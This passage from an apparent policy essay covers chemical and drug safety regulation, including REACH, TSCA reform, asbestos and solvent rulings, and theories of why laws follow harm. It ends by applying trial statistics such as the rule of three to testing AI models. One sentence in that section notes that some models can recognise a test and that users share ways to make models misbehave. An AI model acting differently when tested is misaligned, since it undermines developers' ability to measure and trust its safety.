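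Regulators are still trying to find out who made which PFAS. The EPA issued a broad reporting rule in October 2023 but has since put off the deadline (Bergeson, 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*). In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic measure against the latest delay (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Efforts to make companies pay for cleanup have gone further. That month a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's listing of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous under the Superfund law, which governs polluted sites (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*).

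### How Europe ended grandfathering

European law once had much the same gap. From 1981 companies had to test new substances before selling them, in some cases from as little as 10 kilograms a year. But about 100,000 substances already on the market were exempt. Public authorities had to assess those themselves, and by 2001 they had chosen about 140 for full assessment and finished very few. The European Commission estimated that existing substances made up more than 99 percent of the volume on the market. Companies had introduced only about 2,700 new substances in 20 years, perhaps partly because using an old one was so much easier.

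The REACH regulation, which the EU adopted in December 2006, applied the rule of "no data, no market" to both existing and new substances. Companies had to register the existing ones in stages. The deadline was 2010 for those made in the largest volumes and for some of the most hazardous, 2013 for those above 100 tonnes a year, and 2018 for the rest, down to one tonne. A company that missed its deadline could no longer legally make or import the substance in those amounts.

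The data requirements accumulate as a company's annual volume grows:

| Tonnes a year | Main information added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, damage to genes in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 or more | A 28-day animal study, a first screen for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 or more | A 90-day animal study, effects on development in the womb, long-term harm to aquatic life |
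| 1,000 or more | Fuller studies of reproduction and development and, in some cases, of cancer |

At the two highest levels, a company must get the European Chemicals Agency's consent before starting the additional animal tests. The agency also publishes much of what companies submit, so a researcher or a competitor can look up study results that might have stayed secret in an American notice.

Tonnage is a crude measure of danger, because a substance made in small amounts can be very toxic and one made in huge amounts may never leave a sealed reactor. But companies know their tonnage and regulators can check it, so the duty to test can apply before anyone suspects harm. The GAO had recommended that Congress consider giving the EPA a similar power based on production volume. REACH still leaves gaps, since it exempts most polymers from registration and sets lighter requirements for chemicals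 used up in making other chemicals.

The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH and planned to publish a proposal in 2022, but later moved the date to the end of 2025. The ideas it discussed in 2025 included limiting registrations to ten years and collecting information on polymers. In September 2025 the board that checks the analysis behind the Commission's proposals gave the REACH proposal a negative opinion, and the Commission missed the new date.

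### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016 with support from both parties and from much of the chemical industry, which preferred one national system to a growing number of state laws. Besides requiring a decision on every new chemical, the reform dealt with most of the obstacles that the EPA had described to the GAO:

- The EPA must work through existing chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time and a limit of about three years for each.
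- It must restrict any chemical that it finds to pose an unreasonable risk, and it considers costs only when it chooses how.
- The requirement to choose the least burdensome measure is gone.
- The EPA can require tests by a simple order when it needs them for an evaluation, without first finding a risk.
- Companies must justify most confidentiality claims, which generally expire after ten years unless they renew them.

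Unlike REACH, the reform did not require companies to test the grandfathered chemicals by a fixed date. By 2019 companies had told the EPA that about 40,000 of the chemicals on its inventory were still in use. At the minimum pace of 20 evaluations every three years, the agency would need about 6,000 years to evaluate them all. Many probably need no close study, and the EPA may work faster, but most of these chemicals will remain unevaluated for a very long time.

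### The amended Act in court

In March 2024, the EPA issued a new rule banning the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies were still importing. The bans are phased in over months to years, and they cover uses such as gaskets, replacement brakes, and the diaphragms that some factories use to make chlorine. The rule doesn't cover the older asbestos still in many buildings. Gelman reports that the Trump administration set out to reconsider the rule in 2025 but gave up that July.

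Industry groups challenged the rule as too strict, and a union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The ban therefore stands, 35 years after the same court overturned the first one, but the judges did not consider whether the EPA had justified it.

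Another panel of the court did consider that question for methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. On 15 September 2026 it struck down both the EPA's 2024 rule and the finding of unreasonable risk that supported it, according to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026). The rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges held that the EPA had to assess the risk of each use separately instead of judging the chemical as a whole. They also found too little evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. The agency had already chosen not to defend some of the policies behind the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's report from the hearing, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025).

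Congress had removed the test that defeated the first asbestos ban, but it kept the requirement that a rule rest on "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than federal agencies usually face. The EPA must now supply that evidence for each use of a chemical. A rule can also fall short of this standard by being too lenient. In May 2026, an appeals court for the western states told the EPA to tighten its limits on decaBDE, a flame retardant, or explain better why it had left recycling and waste unregulated (Borst 2026, *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule*).

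The EPA has also proposed narrowing its evaluations. Its draft would let it leave out uses and exposures it thinks unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, according to Latham & Watkins. It has also fallen behind on the restrictions that should follow an evaluation. As of mid-2026, the Act required it to propose rules for 14 chemicals and finish rules for three others, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

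### The drafts before Congress

Reviews of new chemicals have caused the most conflict with industry since 2016. The EPA often misses its 90-day deadline, and every delay now keeps a product off the market. In January 2026, House Republicans published a draft bill that would speed up these reviews and narrow the concerns the EPA could raise (Bloomberg Law, *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law*, 2026). The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, said the bill could reduce the backlog (Chemical Processing, *ACC Backs House Bill Aimed at Reforming TSCA Reviews*, 2026). Woodruff (2026), who studies the health effects of chemicals at the University of California, San Francisco, testified that the bill would significantly weaken the law.

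The Republican committee chair, Shelley Moore Capito, followed with a Senate draft in February. It dealt mainly with new chemicals and would have extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). That power was due to lapse in the autumn, which gave both parties a reason to negotiate. In September, a stopgap spending law extended it without the other changes (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections (Aidala, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026). Unless a draft passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

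## Why does accountability tend to follow harm?

Congress strengthened drug and device law after injuries that the public could see. Asbestos and PFAS injured people more slowly, and the law on chemicals stayed weaker for longer. Political scientists and economists have several explanations for why governments so often act late, but none fits every case.

### Tragedies and policy windows

The most familiar explanation is that politicians respond to outrage. A dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, voters protest, and officials pass a law. Carpenter and Sin call this the tragedy narrative in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, their study of the 1938 drug law. The main rival explanation is capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation to suit themselves.

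The Elixir deaths explain the 1938 rule on safety evidence very well, but reformers had drafted much of the rest of the law four years earlier. Ballentine writes that most of the arguments were over by 1937 and that the deaths sped up the bill's passage, though the apple growers were still fighting it in the spring of 1938.

The public can become outraged without many deaths. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, found little evidence that processed food had poisoned people on a large scale before the 1906 Act. Several bills had failed in the 1890s and early 1900s because producers, officials and reformers wanted different things. *The Jungle* and a series of magazine exposés then angered the public enough to hold a coalition together.

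The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon thought that the problems people worry about, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political mood develop more or less separately. A new law becomes likely when all three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window, and the window soon closes. Thomas Birkland later studied the disasters that open such windows. Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on the idea, these events can also reveal possible future harms, and they work differently across periods and policy fields.

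Kingdon's theory explains the 1962 rule on effectiveness, which had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Kefauver's bill was the solution available when the policy window opened.

Someone also has to use the opportunity that a crisis creates. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, credits the Chamber of Horrors exhibit and women's groups with building support for reform before the Elixir crisis pushed the bill through. The Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, puts more weight on the agency's officials, who looked for chances to expand their influence. Both accounts are plausible, but the theory of policy windows is limited because these opportunities are much easier to identify afterwards than to predict.

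### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake tends to organise better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and be worth $1 to each of 200 million people. The rule is worth twice what it costs. But each company has good reason to spend heavily on fighting it, while hardly anyone will write to Congress over a dollar.

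Safety rules often follow harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, clearly allocated and often short-term, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the 2013 sequel, adds that some scientists resist early action because they want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

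A disaster gives some people a much larger stake in regulation. Before September 1937, every American had a tiny chance of benefiting from a rule on untested medicines. By November, more than a hundred families knew they had lost someone because there was no such rule.

The fight over the 1938 law fits Olson's theory well. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year battle between interest groups. The science journalist Deborah Blum (2012) writes that business opposition frustrated the reformers until the Elixir scandal. But industries do not always oppose regulation. Law and Libecap show that many food producers wanted laws that would hurt their rivals. Dairy farmers campaigned against margarine, which was cheaper than butter, and in 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and charged each manufacturer $600 a year. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder and makers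 of the newer alum-based kind each told the public that the other's product was dangerous.

Larger companies may also prefer one federal rule to many state ones, as some food producers did before 1906 and much of the chemical industry did in 2016. Olson's theory therefore works best where an industry is united against a rule. When companies disagree, some may help to pass it.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

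Late regulation would matter less if the prospect of being sued made companies careful. The standard analysis of when it does is by the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points:

- whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do
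- whether anyone would sue
- how much each system costs to run.

Two of these points often favour liability. A company usually knows its own product better than an official does, so it may find a cheaper way to make it safe. Courts also get involved only when someone has been hurt, whereas a regulator must check harmless products too.

The other two points favour regulation. Suppose a company can spend $3 million on tests that would remove a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the tests are worth the money. But if the company has only $20 million, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss is $2 million, so it saves money by skipping the tests. A much richer company would also save money by skipping them if it expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm because most victims would never sue. Shavell later discussed the inability to pay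 for all the harm as the "judgment-proof problem". Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment generally need direct regulation.

Both problems occurred with the products in this history. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it, and A. H. Robins did so in 1985 because of claims over the Dalkon Shield. DuPont could afford to pay, but for years the people drinking PFOA near its plant did not know they had reason to sue.

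Shavell compares what the regulator knows with what the company knows. The customer's ignorance is a separate problem, which a congressman described in an 1885 speech that Law and Libecap quote. Someone who buys a shoe with a paper sole will find out by wearing it and can make the seller pay, but someone who buys adulterated food may never find out, because detecting the fraud takes a laboratory. Food and drugs also increasingly came from other states, where local courts had little power.

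The Elixir case fits this theory poorly. The victims' families could identify the maker and did collect money, but the threat of a lawsuit had no effect beforehand. A company has to suspect a danger before it can weigh the cost of being sued for it, and apparently nobody at Massengill realised that the solvent was poisonous.

### Slow and untraceable harm

A lawsuit needs a victim who can connect an injury to a product. That is straightforward if a child takes a medicine and is in hospital within days, but very hard if the injury is a common disease that appears 30 years later. By then the company may have closed, the records may be gone, and the patient will have been exposed to thousands of other chemicals.

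Even excellent statistics may not help a patient win in court. Suppose a chemical raises the risk of a common cancer by half in a town where 100 people would have developed that cancer anyway, so 150 people develop it. The chemical caused 50 of the cases, but nobody can tell which 50, and the chance that it caused any particular case is one in three. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 150 patients could lose. On statistics alone, a patient can win only if the chemical more than doubles the risk.

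The political explanations are also weaker when harm is slow. An epidemic of ordinary cancers doesn't become news on any single day, so it doesn't serve as a focusing event. Its victims don't know each other, and many don't know they are victims, so they cannot organise.

The delay between warning and law has ranged from months to decades. Congress passed the 1938 Act less than nine months after doctors in Tulsa reported the first Elixir deaths. It passed the 1962 amendments within 11 months of Lenz's warning to Grünenthal. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and the EPA issued its ban 91 years later.

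Harm is easier to notice when it is unusual, as well as when it appears quickly. Thalidomide had been on sale for four years when Lenz and McBride identified it as the cause of limb defects, and they could trace the defects to the drug mainly because such defects were so rare. A drug that caused the same number of ordinary miscarriages might have stayed on the market much longer.

### The control dilemma

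David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody can foresee its effects then. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

The second half of this dilemma fits chemicals well. The EPA controlled far more new chemicals than existing ones, and the court that overturned its asbestos ban worried about older cars whose brakes depended on the material. The problem may also be getting worse. PreventionWeb, summarising the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, says new technologies now spread faster than before, and society may not be able to recognise their risks quickly enough.

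The first half of the dilemma fits less well, because the dangers of the Elixir and PFOA could have been discovered early. Massengill did not look for them, and DuPont did not share all it knew. The dilemma is much more serious for harms that appear only after decades, or only once millions of people use a product, because no test before sale can run that long or include that many people.

### Disasters without laws, and laws without disasters

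Most of the drug laws discussed so far followed a disaster, but this does not show how often disasters lead to laws, because the examples include only laws that passed. Understanding the link between harm and regulation also requires looking for disasters that did not change the law and rules that were adopted before anyone died.

| | New limits followed | No new federal limits for years |
|---|---|---|
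| **A public disaster came first** | Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide | Dinitrophenol, leaded petrol, the wreck of the *Sultana* |
| **No public disaster came first** | Recombinant DNA, CFCs in aerosol sprays, the margarine tax | Most products, harmful and harmless |

Some disasters, such as those involving dinitrophenol and leaded petrol, changed little. In October 1924, five workers died after making a lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next year. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and the federal government did not limit lead in petrol until the 1970s. The deaths were sudden and easy to trace, but the victims were factory workers, and the harm to everyone else was gradual.

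The best-known rules written before anyone was hurt covered recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the dangers seemed smaller.

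Asilomar shows that people can agree on limits before anyone gets hurt, but the conditions were unusually good. There were few researchers, most depended on public money, and they had no products on sale. Congress considered extending the rules to private companies in 1977 but did not pass a law.

CFCs are a harder case because companies were already selling them in huge quantities when chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could damage the ozone layer. US agencies banned them from most aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans made the ban easier, but other uses lasted much longer. Europe's REACH regulation also responded to a huge backlog of untested chemicals rather than a single poisoning. PreventionWeb notes that five of the European Environment Agency's later case studies show the benefits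 of responding quickly to early warnings.

These few cases show that harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation, although it seems to help a great deal when an organised industry is opposed. There are too few cases to establish how much a disaster raises the chance of a law.

### The steamboat laws

A law passed after a disaster may also fail to prevent the next one. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review article, describes three attempts to make American steamboats safe. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati. About 150 of the 260 to 280 people aboard died or went missing. Congress passed a steamboat safety law that July.

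The 1838 Act required steamboats to pass an inspection, but Congress did not define what made a boiler safe or how many lifeboats were "suitable". Local federal judges, who were not experts themselves, chose the inspectors. The Act barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, which excluded many of the people who understood the boats. Standards varied from place to place.

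In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire while racing a rival down the Hudson River. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. The boat had probably passed its inspection, since carrying passengers without a licence would have counted as manslaughter and its officers were acquitted of that charge. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days after the wreck, specifying boiler materials, a pressure test, numbers of lifeboats, and licences for pilots and engineers.

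Deadlier wrecks in the previous five years had not had the same effect, so laws do not simply follow the number of deaths. *Boiler Wrecks* suggests that the *Henry Clay* became national news because it sank close to New York City and many of the victims were rich and prominent.

The 1852 law still left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying more than 2,400 people, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700. Most were Union soldiers on their way home from prison camps. It remains the deadliest maritime disaster in US history, but Congress took nearly six years to respond. The 1871 Act created a national inspection service with uniform qualifications for its inspectors and the power to limit passenger numbers.

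It is hard to say how badly the earlier laws failed. *Boiler Wrecks* relies on individual disasters and does not compare deaths with the number of people travelling. It also accepts that the 1852 Act made the industry safer. But the weaknesses it identifies in the 1838 Act are real, and the 1906 drug law shared some of them. According to Junod, Harvey Wiley, the chemist most responsible for the 1906 law, expected government chemists to explain violations to companies, which would then correct them. In 1937, Massengill could still sell a poison without testing it.

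### The case for waiting

Acting late can be reasonable, because regulators who wait know more about the danger and the alternatives and can restrict only the products that do harm. A rule written too early may also outlive its purpose. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the speed limits also applied to light motor cars until 1896.

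Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to find out more. The EPA left most existing chemicals untested for decades, so most of that delay produced no knowledge. Waiting also does much less damage when people can stop the harm as soon as they notice it, whereas a worker who has breathed asbestos for 20 years cannot undo the exposure.

Critics of early regulation reply that it would lead governments to waste effort on imaginary dangers. The editors of the European Environment Agency's 2001 report asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that other people had described as false alarms, most of them from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm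 only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

Their table of cases gives these totals:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
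| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms are a vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, extra corn planting in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, and the FDA's long reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria. Only the last two are really rules about a product. The flu campaign was the most harmful. The government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and by mid-December it had received 107 reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

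The low total of false alarms depends heavily on how Hansen and Tickner treat uncertainty. If we leave out the uncertain cases, four of the remaining 32 were false alarms, or one in eight. If half the uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on them all, false alarms would make up 20 of 64 cases, or nearly a third. Some uncertain cases have instead come to look like real risks, such as health problems from Teflon, which DuPont made with PFOA.

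Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the original version of the study, published in *Risk Analysis* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), called risks real on weak grounds. For example, it treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of cause. Such errors would cause false alarms to be counted as real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also list the Dalkon Shield among the alarms that nobody regulated, which is strange because the device helped to bring about the 1976 law.

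A larger problem is that the 88 cases come from governments that mostly waited. Officials who act only on strong evidence will rarely act on a false alarm, so the small number of past mistakes is weak evidence of how many a more cautious policy would produce. Hansen and Tickner offer this as one possible reason for their result, but still conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions. The study shows that critics have greatly exaggerated the number of proven false alarms, but it cannot show that earlier regulation would cost little.

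Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can catch a mistaken rule quickly, whereas a missed danger may do harm for decades. Their two product cases do not support the claim about mistaken rules. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983, and Congress required a warning label on saccharin from 1977 until 2000.

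## What does a test required before sale change?

A law that requires testing before sale moves the burden of proof to the maker. It also means the evidence exists before the public uses the product.

Some companies would test their products even if no law required it, because they expect to pay for enough of the harm their products cause to make testing worthwhile. A simple calculation shows how large that share must be.

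### When a company would test anyway

Suppose a product earns its maker $100 million. It has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and if it is, it does $2 billion of damage. The maker can run a test that costs $5 million, catches 80 percent of harmful products and never fails a safe one. The maker drops any product that fails. Let q be the probability that the maker has to pay for the harm.

- If the maker sells without testing, it earns 100 and expects to pay 10 percent of 2,000q, so its expected profit is 100 - 200q.
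- If it tests first, it drops 8 products in every 100, so its expected earnings fall to 92, or 87 after the cost of the test. Another 2 in every 100 are harmful but pass, so it expects to pay 40q. Its expected profit is 87 - 40q.

Testing is more profitable when 87 - 40q is greater than 100 - 200q, or when q is above about 8 percent. The result for society is profit minus all the damage, whoever pays for it, which is -100 without the test and +47 with it. A company that expects to pay less than 8 percent of the time will therefore skip a test that would make society much better off.

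Eight percent is a low threshold, so even weak liability may be enough when a test is cheap and the company knows the danger. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption changed | The company tests if q exceeds | Result for society with the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | +47 |
| The test also fails 10% of safe products | 14% | +38 |
| The test costs 50 | 36% | +2 |
| The company thinks the chance of harm is only 1% | 36% | +47 |

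The last row resembles the Elixir case. A company that underestimates the danger will skip a cheap and valuable test even if it expects to pay for a third of any harm. A legal duty to test works whatever the company believes about the danger or its chances in court. But the law can force companies to run tests that are barely worth their cost, as in the third row.

### Why the veto matters

Suppose the law requires the test but lets the company sell the product whatever the result. In the example, a product that fails is certainly harmful, because the test never fails a safe one. Selling it still earns 100, and the company expects to pay 2,000q. If q is below 5 percent, the company makes money by selling a product it knows to be dangerous. Society then suffers all the damage and also pays for the test, so the net result is -105.

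Publishing the result might prevent this, since buyers could stay away and victims would find it easier to sue, but a veto does not depend on buyers or lawsuits.

A veto also affects how much testing companies do. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would set for itself, so the company runs more experiments and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Most of the cost of an approval system comes from these experiments rather than the official decision.

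Drug companies also have a reason to protect their standing with the FDA. They tend to make more money from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a very profitable company depends on future approvals. A good reputation can improve its chances of approval and shorten the wait. This incentive is probably much weaker for a company that has only one product or is about to leave the business.

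Carpenter and Ting modeled some of these effects mathematically in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). In their model, the company knows more than the regulator about a product's quality, but neither is certain. The company can apply for approval, pay for another experiment whose result the regulator will see, or give up. A product the company privately rates highly needs one successful experiment to meet the regulator's standard, and a weaker product needs two.

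The regulator cannot tell from a single success whether a product is good or weak. If it approved every product with one success, companies with weaker products would apply too early. It may therefore reject some of these applications, just often enough that a company with a weaker product gains nothing by rushing. The threat of rejection deters companies from submitting the worst products. But the regulator cannot screen out products that fall just below its standard, and it sometimes rejects good ones.

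Most drugs drop out before the FDA has to decide. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached trials in people, and companies had submitted only 2,789 of them for approval, about one in six. The FDA's veto explains only part of this, because some of the other drugs were still in development, and companies would abandon many drugs that don't work even without regulation.

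The model also implies that a long, expensive series of tests can make a product look better than it is, because a regulator may take a company's willingness to keep paying for experiments as a sign that the product is good. Each experiment is a greater burden for a small company, so after long testing the regulator may approve more bad products from small companies. Carpenter and Ting found support for this in the FDA's record.

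### Knowledge that nobody else would pay for

In *Dangerous Times*, Kapczynski (2018) argues that the FDA's main function is to get companies to produce reliable knowledge about drugs, and then to check it. Her argument builds on work by another legal scholar, Rebecca Eisenberg. Defenders of drug approval usually say that it protects patients from dangerous medicines, or certifies quality for buyers who cannot judge it. Critics reply that patients should be free to take their own risks and that private organisations could certify drugs. Kapczynski thinks both sides overlook where the evidence comes from.

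A large trial can cost many millions of dollars, but anyone can use the results once they are out. A patent gives a company a reason to look for favorable evidence about its drug, because nobody else can sell it. The company has an equally strong reason to avoid unfavorable evidence. A competitor could pay for a trial to look for problems, but all the other competitors would benefit without paying. An unregulated market is therefore likely to produce too few trials overall, and too few that might reveal a drug's problems.

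Companies also have some choice about which results other people see. Kapczynski cites a 2008 comparison of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 positive, or about half. But 48 of the 51 studies published in journals reported positive results, so a doctor who had read every published study would have thought 94 percent of the trials had succeeded.

This makes liability less effective too. Patients can't prove that a drug injured them if nobody has studied the injury, and Eisenberg pointed out that a company might reduce its exposure to lawsuits by staying ignorant. In the worked example, skipping the test saves 5 and may also lower q.

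Private reviewers can do some of the FDA's checking, but they have no right to see the data. Cochrane, a respected non-profit group that reviews medical evidence, at first reported largely positive findings on the flu drug Tamiflu. It then spent four years trying to get the unpublished trial data, with help from a medical journal's public campaign. Once it had all the data, it reversed its conclusion and no longer recommended the drug for reducing symptoms. The FDA can demand a company's records and question the company about them. When doubts arose about the diabetes drug Avandia, FDA staff went through the trial's case forms by hand and found deaths that nobody had counted. That work takes a large staff, since a single application can run to more than 400,000 pages.

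Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, but the company generally may not promote it for that use. If the only aim were to protect patients, it would make more sense to restrict the doctors. Kapczynski's argument explains why the rule restricts the company instead. The company is the one that can afford a trial, and the ban on promotion gives it a reason to run one.

A testing requirement does not always add to public knowledge. A company that cannot patent its product, such as the maker of a herbal supplement, may leave the market instead of running the tests. The FDA has also kept much of the data it receives confidential, often releasing it only after long lawsuits, so approval can produce knowledge that mostly stays with the regulator.

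The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies Kapczynski's argument to AI, where developers also have reasons to withhold information. The institute wants developers to keep records of how they build and test their systems, so that outside auditors could check the records and enforcement agencies could use them if something went wrong. It also wants evidence that the systems provide the benefits their developers promise, much as the 1962 law required for drugs. It admits that this is harder for general-purpose systems, whose developers seldom make specific, testable claims.

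The case for compulsory testing is weaker in one respect for AI than for drugs. Once a model is on sale, a university group can ask it thousands of questions fairly cheaply, whereas most outsiders can't run a trial with thousands of patients. But outsiders can't do this before release unless the developer lets them, and they can't see the company's internal records.

### The rule of three

Even a well-run test can miss a rare harm. Statisticians can easily calculate how common a harm could be without appearing in the test.

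Let p be the chance that a product injures any one user. The chance that one user escapes injury is 1 - p, and the chance that n independent users all escape is (1 - p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 - p)^n. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p. So np is about 3, and:

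p ≈ 3/n

If the true risk were higher than 3/n, a test with no injuries would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for use with groups of more than 30 patients. The approximation is too rough for smaller groups, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound, 1 - 0.05^(1/n). With ten patients and no injuries, the exact bound is 26 percent rather than 30.

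If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the upper bound on the rate of liver failure is one in 1,000. If 2 million people then take the drug, as many as 2,000 could have liver failure without contradicting the trial.

That figure is an upper limit, and the true number might be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. It recommends combining the trial's results with other evidence, such as how often similar drugs have damaged the liver.

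Only a small share of the patients who test a drug take it long enough to reveal slow harms. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends that at least 1,500 people take a new drug for a long-term condition that is not life-threatening. But only 300 to 600 of them need to take it for six months, and only 100 for a year. If an injury appears only after a year of use and none of those 100 people has it, the upper bound on its rate is about 3 percent, or 60,000 of 2 million long-term users.

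The same calculation works for an AI model. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations that are representative of real use, and the model never fails seriously. The upper bound on its rate of serious failure is then 3 in 10,000. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, it could fail seriously up to 30,000 times a day. To lower that bound to one serious failure a day, the developer would need 300 million test conversations without one.

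AI developers can run far more tests than drug companies can. Ten million test conversations without a failure would lower the limit to 30 failures a day. But the rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A developer learns much less from a thousand variations on one question than from a thousand different questions. Some real users try hard to make a model misbehave and share the methods that work, and some models can recognise a test. The developer also needs a reliable way to spot failures, which is difficult when the failure is a subtle error in medical advice.

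Monitoring after release can fill part of the gap. In this example, the first day of public use produces 10,000 times as many conversations as the whole test, so someone looking for a failure that the test missed could find it within hours, though only after it has happened to real people.

The rule of three doesn't help when the drug causes an illness that is already common. Suppose 1 percent of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5 percent. Among 2 million users, that increase would mean 10,000 additional heart attacks. If 1,500 patients take the drug and 1,500 take a placebo, researchers should expect 22 or 23 heart attacks in the first group and 15 in the second, a gap that chance could easily produce. They would need nearly 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

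Trials are seldom that large because, according to the FDA, companies typically choose the size needed to show a benefit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) therefore warns drug-safety staff not to dismiss a concern just because a trial recorded no cases. The trial may have been too short or too small, or left out the patients most at risk.

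### What the Vioxx trials missed

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. It appealed mainly because it seemed gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck's own scientists had worried early on that it might affect the heart, but Kapczynski reports that Merck designed none of its approval studies to measure that risk.

The trials also showed little about how Vioxx affected people with heart disease, because their design largely excluded them. But many likely users had heart trouble. In Western Australia in 2000, nearly 69 percent of older patients on arthritis medicines were also taking medicines for heart or circulatory disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*.

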